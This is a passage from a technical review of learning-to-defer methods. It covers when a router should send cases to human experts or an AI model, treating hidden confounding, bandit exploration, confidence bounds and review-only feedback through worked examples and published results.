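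The team is guaranteed to do no worse than the humans did only under several conditions. The chosen Γ must be at least as large as the true value, every action must have some chance of being taken, outcomes must be bounded, and training must find the policy with the best worst case. The humans must also keep deciding as they did in the log. Even a router that defers every case to the humans would meet this guarantee.

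### What caution costs

Deferring too much can worsen outcomes as well as take up the human's time. The log in the drug example would look the same if the doctor had chosen treatments by coin toss, 80% of all patients scored −2 with the drug and −1 without it, and the rest scored 0 either way. Giving everyone the drug would then average −1.6, but a router that used Γ = 4 would still send the patients to the doctor, which is worse by 0.4 per patient. Trusting the log when the doctor is perceptive loses only 0.2 per patient. Collecting more records of this kind would not help the hospital tell which of the two situations it is in.

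The amount of deferral also depends on how tightly one calculates the worst case. The calculation above lets each weight take its least favourable value separately. With Γ = 2, for example, every treated patient gets a weight of 1.5, so together they represent only three-quarters of all patients, and the rest count as zero. Requiring the treated patients to represent everybody gives a better limit. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive limits that are *sharp*, meaning that no tighter ones are valid under the same assumption. For the drug example, the two calculations give:

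| Γ | Worst case, loose limit | Worst case, sharp limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| 2 | −1.20 | −1.40 |
| 3 | −1.07 | −1.20 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −0.88 | −0.88 |

The doctor averages −1.2, so if her time is free, a router that uses the loose limit defers to her once Γ exceeds 2, and one that uses the sharp limit defers once Γ exceeds 3. When Γ is between 2 and 3, the router with the loose limit sends patients to the doctor even though the assumption implies that the model would do better.

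Hess and colleagues criticise Kallus and Zhou's earlier method, which has no deferral option, for being too cautious in this way. They also consider it unstable because it must search for the worst weights while training the policy. Their own limit is a formula, so training only has to minimise it.

Even with sharp bounds, nearly every case goes to humans when Γ is large enough. As Γ grows, the worst case approaches one where everyone who got a different action would have had the worst result recorded for the model's choice. If asking a human is free, a case then goes to the model only if that worst result is better than the average result when humans chose a different action, which is rare.

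### Deferring when the best action is unclear

Other methods bound the outcomes of each action instead of the weights. A simple one estimates a range for the difference between two treatments and defers to the human if the range includes zero. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, object that this rule does not account for how good the human is. Their method, CARED, assigns a penalty to each action and to deferring, then trains with a version of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss. The penalty for an action is the alternative's best possible outcome minus the action's worst possible outcome. The penalty for deferring is the outcome that the alternative to the human's action could have achieved minus the outcome the human actually got. This penalty is lower when calculated from the low end of the alternative's range than from the high end.

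In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the cost of deferring depends too much on luck. In their example, higher outcomes are better, and a patient's average outcome lies between 5 and 15 without treatment and between 8 and 18 with it. If an expert treats the patient and the outcome is 17, the cost of deferring is 5 − 17 = −12. If the outcome is 9, the cost is −4, although the record and the decision are the same. Their method ignores the individual outcome. It sets the target probability of deferring to the length of the ranges' overlap (8 to 15) divided by the length of their full span (5 to 18), which is 7/13, or 0.54. It gives treatment a score of 0.61 because the range with treatment is higher, so it treats the patient.

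This makes training steadier, but it drops the comparison with the human. In the drug example with Γ = 4, the sharp range is −1.75 to −1.0 with the drug and −0.875 to −0.5 without it. The ranges don't overlap, so the target probability of deferring is zero and everyone gets the drug, as they do under the simple rule. The drug is the better single choice for the group, but the doctor does better still by choosing separately for each patient. CARED defers here if it uses the low end of the alternative's range, but not if it uses the high end.

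CARED also has a guarantee that it does at least as well as the human and the simple rule. However, the proof assumes that the ranges contain each patient's own outcomes, whereas the method estimates ranges for averages. In the example, every patient who takes the drug scores either −2 or 0, and both are outside the range of −1.75 to −1.0.

### Tests with simulated experts

Ghoummaid and Shalit repeated a simulation from Gao and Yin's paper ten times, each time with 2,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases. The information missing from the record was whether the treatment would help each person. The true Γ was about 12, so where the record alone suggested even odds, the simulated human chose the better option about 92% of the time. The researchers then ran each method with assumed values of Γ from about 1 to 55.

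Gao and Yin's method did better than the human only when the assumed Γ was fairly close to 12, and it did noticeably worse at many other values. That is expected when Γ is too small, but the guarantee should hold for any value above 12, since the method could always have deferred every case to the human. Noisy weights or imperfect training probably explain the losses. CARED beat the human at every value that Ghoummaid and Shalit tried.

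Li, Liu and colleagues ran the same simulation and found that CARED also got much worse when Γ was far from the truth, while their own method stayed stable. The two papers therefore disagree about how robust CARED is. Each group found that its own method performed best, so someone with no stake in the result would need to repeat the test.

The second test in both papers used real records from a programme for premature infants, with simulated outcomes. Ghoummaid and Shalit made their expert perfect whenever the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was true in 59% of cases. CARED performed best when it deferred about 60% of cases, which suggests that it had learned where the expert was strong. Gao and Yin's method deferred only a small fraction of cases, so worst-case training doesn't always send more work to humans. In Li, Liu and colleagues' version of the test, their own method achieved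 better outcomes than CARED while deferring less than a third as often.

A router can more easily find the expert's strength in this test because it depended on something in the record, but a real doctor's advantage may come from information the record lacks.

### Choosing Γ

We can't learn the true value of Γ from the log, but we can use the log to judge roughly how large it might be. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) remove each recorded factor in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. Suppose a patient's chance of treatment is 60% when the estimate uses age and 40% when it doesn't. The odds change from 1.5 to 0.67, a factor of 2.25, so a hidden factor as influential as age would need a Γ of at least 2.25. However, what a doctor notices at the bedside may influence her far more than age does, so this method can understate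 Γ.

A randomised trial provides firmer evidence. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) shows how to combine a trial with a log to get a lower limit on the true Γ. In the drug example, a large trial would find that the drug averages −1.0, and no Γ below 4 can reconcile that with the log's −1.6. A trial can therefore show that a chosen Γ is too small, but not that it is large enough.

Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest choosing Γ so that the model defers only as many cases as the staff can handle. This is practical, but the value then reflects the size of the staff instead of what the doctors knew. If the chosen value is below the true Γ, the improvement guarantee no longer applies.

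The choice can change who gets help. Jin and colleagues studied a US job-training programme in which a method that ignored hidden confounding recommended training for nearly everyone. As they increased Γ, the recommendations narrowed to people with more education but lower past earnings. Caution doesn't always mean intervening less, though. For Head Start, a US preschool programme for low-income families, the method that ignored confounding enrolled no children, while the cautious one gave priority to children from poorer families with less-educated mothers. Jin and colleagues also consider letting people decide whether to enrol when the limits are too wide to justify assigning them, which is a form of deferral where the expert is the person affected.

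### Using the human's choice as information

A system could also ask the human first and treat the answer as evidence about what the record lacks. In the drug example, a patient the doctor wants to treat has an 80% chance of being a responder. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) proves that the best policy using the human's choice as an input does at least as well as both the human and the best policy that ignores that choice. But the human must then judge every case, so the system saves none of her time. Such a policy can also be impossible to learn from the log, because learning it requires knowing how the patients the doctor treated would have done without treatment.

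When decisions extend over time, the human's information advantage over the record may eventually disappear. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) proposes following the physician's usual care early on, when she may know much that the record doesn't contain. Later, the record includes the patient's response to treatment, side effects and test results, and a rule based on it can take over. Here the router decides when to switch from the physician to the model.

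If the record never includes what the doctor saw, a small experiment could still distinguish the perceptive doctor from the one tossing a coin. The hospital would give the drug to some patients the doctor had decided not to treat. Their outcomes would average −0.4 if she had read their type correctly four times out of five, and −1.6 if she had been guessing. Ten such patients would usually be enough to tell, although if she was perceptive, each would do 0.4 worse on average than if the hospital had followed her decision.

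## Exploring when only the chosen route's outcome is seen

A router in live use can gather evidence that no log of past decisions contains, because it can try a route to learn its outcome. It sets the probability of choosing each route, so nobody has to estimate propensities. It can also take actions that the humans always avoided. Because it chooses using only the record and chance, no unrecorded factor can influence both its choices and the outcomes. However, exploring sends some people's cases to the route that looks worse.

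In the simplest version, the model is fixed, and the model and one human are the two actions of a contextual bandit. The router picks one of them to decide each case, then learns whether the chosen one decided correctly. It can therefore learn about either route, unlike the system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which gets the right answer only after an expert reviews the case. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice between deciding for oneself and delegating to an AI system as a simpler bandit, in which each option has one average reward and the learner has no information about the case before choosing. In the paper's preliminary simulations, a standard bandit algorithm converged on the better option.

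### How a greedy router gets stuck

A *greedy* router always uses the route with the best record so far, like the news site that stayed with article B. On the forum's ironic messages, the human is right 90% of the time and the model 70%. If the router starts by trying each route once, there is a 7% chance (0.1 × 0.7) that the human gets her message wrong and the model gets its message right. The human's record is then 0%, and the model's can never fall to 0%, so the router never sends her another ironic message. Over 10,000 ironic messages, this causes about 2,000 extra mistakes.

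Longer trials make this less likely but don't rule it out. A moderator who is right 90% of the time still has a 1.3% chance of getting at least four out of ten messages wrong. If her record stands at 60% and the model's settles near 70%, the router may never return to her. A router that keeps separate records for 80 kinds of message will have about one such start on average. The router keeps using a worse route after a lucky start, so that route's record falls, but it stops using a better route after an unlucky start, so that record doesn't change.

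*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved that this is a general problem. When two options are close in quality, the chance that a greedy learner permanently settles on the worse one shrinks no faster than about 1/√N, where N is the number of initial trials of each. A hundred times as many trials might therefore reduce the risk only tenfold. The risk falls much faster when the difference in quality is larger, because larger differences are easier to detect.

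*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) notes that a greedy learner's regret varies widely from one run to the next. In most runs the learner finds the better option and loses little, but in a few it loses on nearly every case. An organisation with a single router gets only one run, so it can't average its losses over many.

### Confidence bounds

The usual remedy is to rank each route by the best performance that its record makes plausible. Banihashem and colleagues write this *upper confidence bound* as

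average result so far + √(η / n)

where n is the number of times the router has used the route, and η (eta) sets how cautious the bound is. The true average lies within √(η/n) of the observed one with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2η). A route that the router has rarely tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Suppose we expect 10,000 ironic messages and set η to the natural logarithm of that number, 9.2. The human has been right on six of ten messages, so her bound is 0.6 + 0.96 = 1.56. The model has been right on seven of ten, so its bound is 1.66 and the router sends it the next message. Bounds above 1 aren't possible accuracies, but they still rank the routes. If the model stays 70% accurate, its bound drops to 1.54 after three more messages, and the router sends the next one to the human.

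As the human's record recovers towards 90%, the router uses the model less. The model's bound falls below 0.9 after about 230 messages, so the router sends it at most about that many. Each adds 0.2 mistakes on average, for a total of about 46 instead of 2,000. In general, the regret of such a method is of order log T divided by the gap between the two routes, which here is 9.2/0.2, or 46.

The bonus has to grow with the number of cases, T. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for any fixed η, the learner has a fixed chance of getting stuck, so its expected regret grows in proportion to T. A pessimistic learner, which ranks options by the bottom of their plausible range, can get stuck about as easily as a greedy one.

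These methods can't avoid all the loss, because two routes can be too similar to tell apart. If their accuracies differ by one percentage point, 10,000 cases are barely enough to identify the better one. The learner will send about half of the cases to the worse route and lose about 50 correct answers. A larger gap would mean a greater loss per mistake but would be easier to detect, and a smaller gap would mean a smaller loss. The loss is therefore greatest when the gap is about 1/√T. At that gap it is of order √T, which is the usual limit on what an algorithm can guarantee when it doesn't know the gap in advance.

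The same trap exists when no router assigns the cases and each doctor decides for herself whether to rely on a model, after looking at her colleagues' results, because each would rather let somebody else experiment. If each person makes several decisions in a row, she has some reason to experiment for her own benefit. But *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, the group still has a positive chance of settling on the worse option for any fixed number of decisions per person. The 2023 paper, however, shows that a small share of optimists, who favour whatever has been tried least, can do much of the exploring for everyone.

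### A model that is still learning

All of this assumed a fixed model. If the model also has to learn to answer from the same feedback, each possible answer becomes a separate action. When there are more than two possible answers, a wrong one doesn't reveal the right one. An untrained model that sorts news stories into four topics is wrong three times out of four, and each mistake rules out only one topic.

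Dang and colleagues present an algorithm for this problem that also handles changes in which experts are available. In their main experiment, the system can pick one of four topics or one of three experts, so it has seven actions when every expert is available. If it picks a topic, it learns only whether the topic was right. If it picks an expert, it learns whether the expert was right and what the expert cost.

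The algorithm first scores the actions. Each topic and each expert has its own weights, one for each feature of the story, plus a constant. The score is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, plus the constant, and the available action with the highest score is the system's preferred one.

The loss function introduced later requires the available scores to add up to zero. When an expert is absent, the remaining scores generally don't, so the algorithm subtracts their average from each. For example, scores of 5, 2 and −1 become 3, 0 and −3. This *projection* keeps the differences between the scores, so the preferred action stays the same. The absent expert's weights don't change, so the algorithm can use them again when the expert returns.

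Next, the system decides whether to explore. With probability 1 − γ (gamma) it takes the preferred action, and with probability γ it picks at random from all the available actions, including the preferred one. With seven actions and γ = 0.1, the preferred action has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/7, or about 0.914, and each of the others has a probability of 0.1/7, or about 0.014.

The system then has to learn from the result. If it knew the right topic and how every expert would have done, it could use the following surrogate loss:

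loss(right topic) + sum over available experts of (1 − c) · loss(that expert)

Here c is the expert's mistake and fee combined, scaled between zero and one. The loss for a target action sums max(0, 1 + score) over all the other available actions. Reducing this loss pushes the other scores down towards −1, and because the scores add to zero, the target's score rises.

The system sees only one of these terms at most, so it divides that term by the probability of the action it took. This is inverse propensity weighting again, with propensities that the system knows exactly. On average over the random choices, the result equals the full loss. With γ = 0.1 and a fee of 0.1, as in the news experiment, the weights on each lesson are:

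| Action taken | Weight if right | Weight if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred topic | 1.09 | 0 |
| Another topic, by exploration | 70 | 0 |
| An expert, by exploration | 64 | 0 |

Because of the zeros, the system changes its weights only after a success. When it picks a wrong topic, it doesn't even lower that topic's score. Each wrong answer does some harm without directly improving later choices, though the weighting compensates for this on average.

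Finally, the algorithm moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the estimated loss. Before the first update, all scores are zero. If the system then takes an action with a weight of 1 and succeeds, that action's weights move 6/7 of a step towards the story's features, and the other six actions' weights each move 1/7 of a step away. With a weight of 70, the moves are 60 steps and 10 steps. If the weights as a whole grow beyond a fixed limit, B, the algorithm shrinks them back to it.

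When the system defers, it learns about the expert but not about the topics. A practical system would usually also have the expert's answer, which is the correct label whenever the expert is right. The published update doesn't use that label, so deferring to a competent expert doesn't train the model.

### The price of reweighting

If an outcome is seen only once in 70 cases and is weighted by 70 to compensate, the estimate is correct on average but varies widely. When the true value is 1, each case contributes either 0 or 70, with a standard deviation of about 8.3. Averaging over 10,000 cases still leaves a typical error of 0.08.

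Exploring less makes this worse. With γ = 0.01, the weight rises to 700 and the standard deviation to 26. Exploring more reduces the noise but wastes more cases. Over T cases, exploration causes regret of at most γT, while noisy updates cause regret of order √(T/γ). The two are equal when γ is about T^(−1/3), which makes total regret of order T^(2/3). Dang and colleagues therefore let γ shrink as t^(−1/3), where t is the number of cases so far. Over 100,000 cases, this means about 3,200 random choices.

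Slivkins derives the same rate for *epsilon-greedy*, a simple bandit algorithm that also explores at random. Random exploration is less efficient than using confidence bounds because it tries clearly bad actions as often as those nearly as good as the best one.

### What the guarantees cover

Let N be the number of topics plus experts, and ρ (rho) a limit on the size of the inputs. Dang and colleagues prove that the algorithm's expected regret is at most of order

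(B · N^(3/2) · ρ + 1) · T^(2/3)

and, under an extra condition, at most of order

B · N^(3/2) · ρ · √T + B² · N³ · ρ².

The abstract in the conference proceedings gives simpler bounds, N · T^(2/3) and N · √T, which the revised paper replaces with these.

The algorithm is compared with the best single set of linear weights, chosen with hindsight and adjusted each time for whichever experts are available. This rule can defer, so the algorithm has to compete with a good combination of classifier and experts, not just a good classifier. Dang and colleagues didn't choose a stricter standard, in which the rule could change freely from case to case, because such a rule could fit even random labels and no learner could match it. With four equally likely topics and experts who are always wrong, the learner would lose three-quarters of a point per case on average.

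The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, the experts' availability and their costs, as long as the adversary doesn't react to the learner's random choices. The right answer must be drawn from a fixed probability distribution for each input. Costs must lie between zero and one, and the class of rules must be rich enough that reducing the surrogate loss reduces real mistakes at least as fast.

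The proof also assumes that one fixed set of weights minimises the surrogate loss on every case, which is hard to satisfy. With seven actions, the minimum gives the best action a score of 6 and each of the others −1. Unless only one action has any chance of success, a linear rule would have to produce exactly these two scores on every case. It could do so if the input only identified the case as one of a few kinds, but is unlikely to if the input is thousands of word counts. Varying availability makes this harder, because the best action has to lead the others by 7 points when all seven actions are available and by 6 when one expert is away. Fixed weights can't do both unless the input also records which experts are available. When the assumption fails, the bound gains a term that can grow in proportion to T.

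The extra condition for the √T bound is stricter. Each topic has a value equal to its probability of being right, and each expert has a value of one minus the expected cost. In every case, the best action must account for at least 1 − 1/√T of the total value, which is 99% when T is 10,000. But the topics' values alone add up to 1, and no expert's value can exceed 1, so an expert never accounts for more than half of the total. The condition therefore rules out every case that the system ought to defer. It also requires the available experts to be nearly useless, with a combined value of at most about 0.01 when T is 10,000. Dang and colleagues call this a theoretical regime and don't claim that their experiments meet it.

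The constants are also large. With seven actions, the paper's proof that B is large enough needs B = 7, so B · N^(3/2) is about 130 even if ρ is as low as 1. Ignoring the unstated constant factor, the first bound exceeds T until T reaches about 2.2 million. A learner can lose at most one point per case, so the bound is uninformative for shorter runs. The exploration schedule for the second bound would pick actions at random half the time for the first 67,000 cases.

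For a fixed set of experts, the usual √T limit still applies because the problem includes standard contextual bandits as a special case. Older algorithms reach that rate without the extra condition, but they keep a running weight for every candidate router, which is impractical when there are many routers. Dang and colleagues' algorithm needs only one pass over its own weights per case.

### News stories and photographs

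The news experiment uses the Reuters4 dataset, in which each story has 47,236 features and belongs to one of four topics. Dang and colleagues ran their system on the first 100,000 stories, five times in each of three settings. Each of the three simulated experts was always right on two topics and guessed on the others, with overall accuracies of 62%, 61% and 50%.

In the first setting, the experts were always available and their skills were fixed. In the second, their availability started at 70% and drifted. In the third, their skills drifted as well. For example, the first expert's skill gradually shifted from topics 1 and 2 to topics 3 and 4. Dang and colleagues report that the system's accuracy rose over the run even in the third setting, and that the experts were highly accurate on the stories the system sent them. They present these results as curves, without final figures.

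The curves are evidence that the system can match stories to experts while both are changing. They don't show that deferring was worthwhile, because the baseline described for this dataset picks actions at random. A system that learned the four topics and never consulted anyone would have been a harder test. The experiments also used an adaptive method, AdaGrad, instead of the step sizes from the proofs, and a different exploration schedule, so the guarantees wouldn't apply even if the data met the assumptions.

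For photographs, the researchers used CIFAR10H, the set with crowdworkers' labels in ten classes, and added visual noise to the images. They grouped the human labels into three "experts" and made each one unreliable outside four classes, which lowered their accuracy to between 43% and 45%. The comparison was with a system that used the classifier when its confidence was at least 50% and otherwise asked an expert at random. The averages over five runs were:

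| | Learned system | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Average loss, with fees | 0.395 | 0.413 |
| Share of images sent to experts | 94.8% | 55.4% |
| First expert's accuracy when asked | 72.5% | 42.3% |
| Second expert's accuracy when asked | 79.7% | 34.5% |
| Third expert's accuracy when asked | 57.6% | 42.9% |

The learned system was clearly better at choosing experts. But it sent them 95% of the images, and combining the figures in the table suggests that it did little better than guessing on the rest. By the same calculation, the classifier in the confidence rule was right on more than 80% of the images it kept. Combining that classifier with the learned choice of experts would probably have beaten both systems.

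A likely explanation is that the system got stuck in a new way, by deferring to the expert before the network had learned much. An untrained network is right on one image in ten, while an expert is right on more than four in ten, so the system learns to defer, which doesn't train the network. After that, the network improves only when exploration happens to pick the right class, which is rare with thirteen actions. In theory, random exploration keeps the system from getting stuck permanently, but it can take too long to be useful.

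### Who bears the cost of exploration

The exploration schedule in the Reuters4 experiment picks a random action for about 6,100 of the 100,000 stories. When all the experts are available, a random action is right only 39% of the time, because three of the four topics are wrong for each story and the experts are often wrong too, so about 3,700 of those stories would get the wrong topic. That does no harm in a test on archived news, but a hospital using the same method would give some patients random diagnoses.

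In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018), Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues describe exploration in lending, criminal justice and drug trials as sacrificing one person's well-being for the possible benefit of others. They see this as a question of fairness, since the person who gets the worse decision doesn't benefit from what is learned. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) calls exploration in medicine potentially unethical.

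How much harm exploration does depends on what the system explores. On ironic messages, a router that chooses at random between a moderator and a trained model is right 80% of the time, compared with 90% if it always asks the moderator. A system that chooses at random among possible answers does far worse. Where mistakes hurt people, it therefore seems safer to train the model beforehand and explore only between routes that are each good enough to use alone.

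Methods that use confidence bounds also reduce the harm, because they stop sending cases to a route once there is strong evidence against it. Several already exist for deferral. For example, Montreuil and colleagues test SleepingLinUCB, which keeps a separate linear model of each expert's results and considers only available experts. Unlike Dang and colleagues' method, it assumes that those results are roughly linear in the case's features.

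Kannan and colleagues show that a greedy learner, which does no deliberate exploration, can succeed when rewards are linear in the features and the cases vary enough, though it may need some initial training data. Suppose the moderator's accuracy depends on a message's length and amount of slang. Even a router that underrates her will find some messages on which she looks like the better choice, and her results on those messages will improve its estimates for all the others. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that, under such conditions, a greedy learner does almost as well as any algorithm could on the same problem, with average regret of order T^(1/3) at worst.

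This doesn't help a router that keeps a separate record for each kind of case, because nothing it learns about spam carries over to irony. The linear assumption can also fail for the group that needs protection, such as patients with a rare condition whose results don't follow the general pattern. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that greedy methods can fail badly in the worst case, but that in industry random exploration is often costly and seems to add little.

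*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* proposes a compromise called Greedy-First, which starts as a greedy algorithm and begins to explore only if the data indicate that it needs to. In the paper's tests, it did better than standard methods that explore from the start. The decision to explore has to depend on whether the data are varied enough to reveal a mistake, not simply on poor results, because a router stuck on the worse route may get steady, acceptable ones.

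Herrmann and colleagues think trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. For high-impact or one-off decisions, they would instead calculate in advance whether delegating is worthwhile, using the delegator's beliefs about how accurate the other party is, how closely its goals match the delegator's, and what options it has. This avoids causing harm while the system learns, but the calculation is only as reliable as those beliefs.

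## When only human review reveals the right answer

The router in the previous section learned from whichever route it used. With *review-only feedback*, as in content moderation, it learns only from the cases it sends to a human.

As a result, the router's overestimates of the model last much longer than its underestimates. A router that underrates the model keeps sending cases for review, and the labels soon correct its estimate. If it overrates the model, it accepts the model's answers without review and gets no labels that could reveal the error.

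Computer scientists have studied this problem since 1992 under the name *apple tasting*. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, describe the original example, a packing plant where tasting an apple is the only way to find out whether it is bad, and mention spam filtering as a modern case. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, show how missing labels affect the number of mistakes when one of the rules the learner considers is always right. With full feedback, the number of mistakes over T cases either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T. With apple-tasting feedback, it can also grow as √T. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, find that when the learner can choose the order of the cases, which a live router rarely can, there are also problems where mistakes keep growing but no faster than log T.

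### How a lucky start becomes permanent

Suppose a mistake adds a loss of 1, a review adds a loss of 0.25, and the label arrives at once. Accepting the model's answers is worthwhile if the model is right at least 75% of the time. If it is right only 60% of the time, accepting adds an average loss of 0.40 per case, 0.15 more than a review.

A greedy learner reviews the first case and then chooses whichever option looks better on the record so far. With probability 0.6, the first label shows that the model was right. The model's record is then 100%, so the learner accepts the next answer. Accepting gives no label, so the record never changes and the learner accepts every later answer too. This outcome alone adds 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 to expected regret per case, or 900 over 10,000 cases.

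Lucky runs can also end the reviews later, which adds to the loss. If the first label shows a mistake but the next three don't, the record reaches 75% and the reviews stop. Counting all such runs, the learner stops reviewing for good about 73% of the time, and its expected regret is about 0.11 per case.

Now suppose the model is right 90% of the time, so each review wastes 0.15. If the first label shows a mistake, the learner keeps reviewing until the model's observed accuracy reaches 75%, which takes five more reviews on average. Those reviews waste an average total of 0.75, however many cases follow.

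### Counting doubt against the model

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* presents KL-PBD, an algorithm that avoids the trap by sending the model's answers for human review until there is strong evidence that they are good enough. The model is a fixed language model, and each of its answers comes with a confidence level, such as the number of times it gave the same answer in 20 attempts. KL-PBD estimates the accuracy at each of K levels from the reviewed cases at that level, rather than assuming that 80% agreement means 80% accuracy.

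KL-PBD uses the lowest accuracy that the record makes plausible. If the model was right in a share p of n reviews, this lower bound is the smallest q, no higher than p, for which

n · [p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ log T + log log T

The expression in square brackets is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly a true accuracy of q would explain the observed share p.

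In the example above, with 10,000 cases, KL-PBD accepts the model's answers once the lower bound reaches 75%. After one correct answer, the bound is almost zero. It would take 40 correct answers in a row to raise the bound to 75%, and a model that is right 60% of the time has about a one in 750 million chance of starting that way. If the model is right 90% of the time, KL-PBD reviews about 160 cases before it accepts any, which wastes about 24 in total. With a million cases, the total waste rises only to about 34.

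This caution about the model follows the same principle as the confidence bounds in the previous section. If we measure rewards relative to accepting the model's answer, accepting always earns zero, and reviewing earns the loss it prevents minus the fee. Each review reveals this reward. With immediate review, each confidence level is therefore an ordinary bandit problem in which one action has a known reward, and being pessimistic about the model amounts to being optimistic about reviewing.

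When experts have a backlog, the threshold also depends on the queue. Deferring a case costs the fee plus the expected increase in later waiting costs, including the delay to other cases. KL-PBD calculates this by working backwards from the last case. In the main tests, a review cost 0.25, each waiting case cost 0.03 per round, and the experts finished a case in 35% of rounds. Sending a case to an empty queue adds at least 0.06 in waiting costs, which lowers the threshold from 75% to at most 69%. The threshold falls further as the queue grows, and once eight cases are waiting, the algorithm can't defer another.

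Pessimism can occasionally have the opposite effect here. If the lower bounds underrate the model, the calculation overestimates future deferrals and makes the queue look busier than it will be. KL-PBD may then accept an answer it should have sent for review.

The paper's regret bounds allow for this. They compare KL-PBD with the best policy that knows the accuracy at every level and has the same queue. If each accuracy is either equal to the relevant thresholds or at least γ away from them, regret is at most of order K · log T / γ. Regardless of the gaps, regret is at most of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The researchers also prove that these rates are nearly the best possible. Any algorithm that does well on every problem must have regret of order log T on some of them, and for any algorithm there are accuracies that cause regret of order √(KT).

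### Tests with language models

The researchers tested KL-PBD on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). Small language models from the Qwen family answered each question 20 times. Each run drew 100,000 questions at random, and the answer key played the expert. The average regret, measured in wrong answers, was:

| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Score at face value |
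|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

KL-PBD+ is a variant that accepts answers on less evidence. The greedy rule uses the observed accuracy instead of the lower bound. The rule in the last column learns nothing about accuracy and treats 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right.

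On the medical questions, agreement among a model's answers did not reliably indicate that they were correct. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Using the agreement score without correcting it led to 20 to 65 times as much regret as KL-PBD+ and about 14 to 26 times as much as KL-PBD. For the larger model, this amounts to about 2.6 extra wrong answers per hundred questions.

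The score was more informative on mathematics, and the face-value rule did better than KL-PBD in two of those four tests. Its advantage was shrinking, because its regret grows in proportion to the number of questions. After 200,000 questions, the face-value rule's regret was 465 in one test and 298 in the other, compared with 545 and 318 for KL-PBD. Learning the accuracies therefore helps most when the score is misleading or the system will run for a long time. KL-PBD+ did best in all six tests, but the regret bounds above are for KL-PBD.

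The greedy rule's regret varied widely between runs. With a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on NuminaMath, it ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs. For every combination of model and questions, runs with fewer reviews tended to have more regret, which is consistent with lucky starts stopping the reviews too early. The problem also occurs without the queue. With immediate review and the larger model on MedMCQA, the greedy rule's regret over 50,000 questions was about 2,580, compared with 113 for KL-PBD.

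These tests assumed that the accuracy at each level never changes. Once KL-PBD accepts all the answers at some level, it gets no more labels for that level. If harder questions began to arrive, it would keep accepting the answers because it would have no labels to reveal the extra mistakes.

### Limiting mistakes instead of pricing them

KL-PBD requires a numerical penalty for each mistake, but in medicine or security it may be more natural to demand that mistakes be rare. In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) consider N candidate rules, each of which can answer a case or abstain. Abstaining sends the case to a slower, more reliable decision-maker and is the only way to see the right answer. They compare the learner with the rule that abstains least among those that never make a mistake.

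The method discards a candidate as soon as a label shows that it would have answered wrongly. If the remaining candidates all agree on a case, the learner follows them. Otherwise, with a small probability p, it abstains to see the label, and the rest of the time it gives one of their answers.

With p = 1%, this causes at most about 100 unnecessary reviews in 10,000 cases, but a bad candidate can make about 100 mistakes before a review reveals one. With p = 10%, the figures are 1,000 reviews and 10 mistakes. The best balance makes both totals grow as √T for a fixed list of candidates. Gangrade and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes multiplied by the number of unnecessary reviews is at least of order T in the worst case, so no method can guarantee a better rate for both.

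A version of the method was tested on photographs and gas-sensor readings. None of the 600 candidates was free of mistakes, so this version discarded a candidate only when its errors exceeded a small allowance. The learner came close to the best trade-off between mistakes and abstentions that any candidate achieved in hindsight. In the sensor test, however, the learner had data from eight sensors, and the output of a model that used all 16 was treated as the right answer. The test therefore measured agreement with a better-informed model, which could itself be wrong.

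In *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025), a hospital sees each patient's symptoms and either pays for a test that reveals whether the patient is ill or decides without one. With high probability, the share of wrong decisions must stay below a limit, such as 5%, from the first patient to the last.

Baharav and colleagues' algorithm, SCOUT, assumes that a weighted sum of the symptoms determines the risk of illness. It tests patients whose estimated risk falls in a band around 50%. The band starts wide to allow for errors in the estimates and narrows as they improve. Baharav and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SCOUT keeps its error rate within the limit and needs about √T more tests than a baseline given the true risks from the start. In simulations, SCOUT's error rate began far below the limit and approached it without going over, while the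 baseline's often exceeded it by chance.

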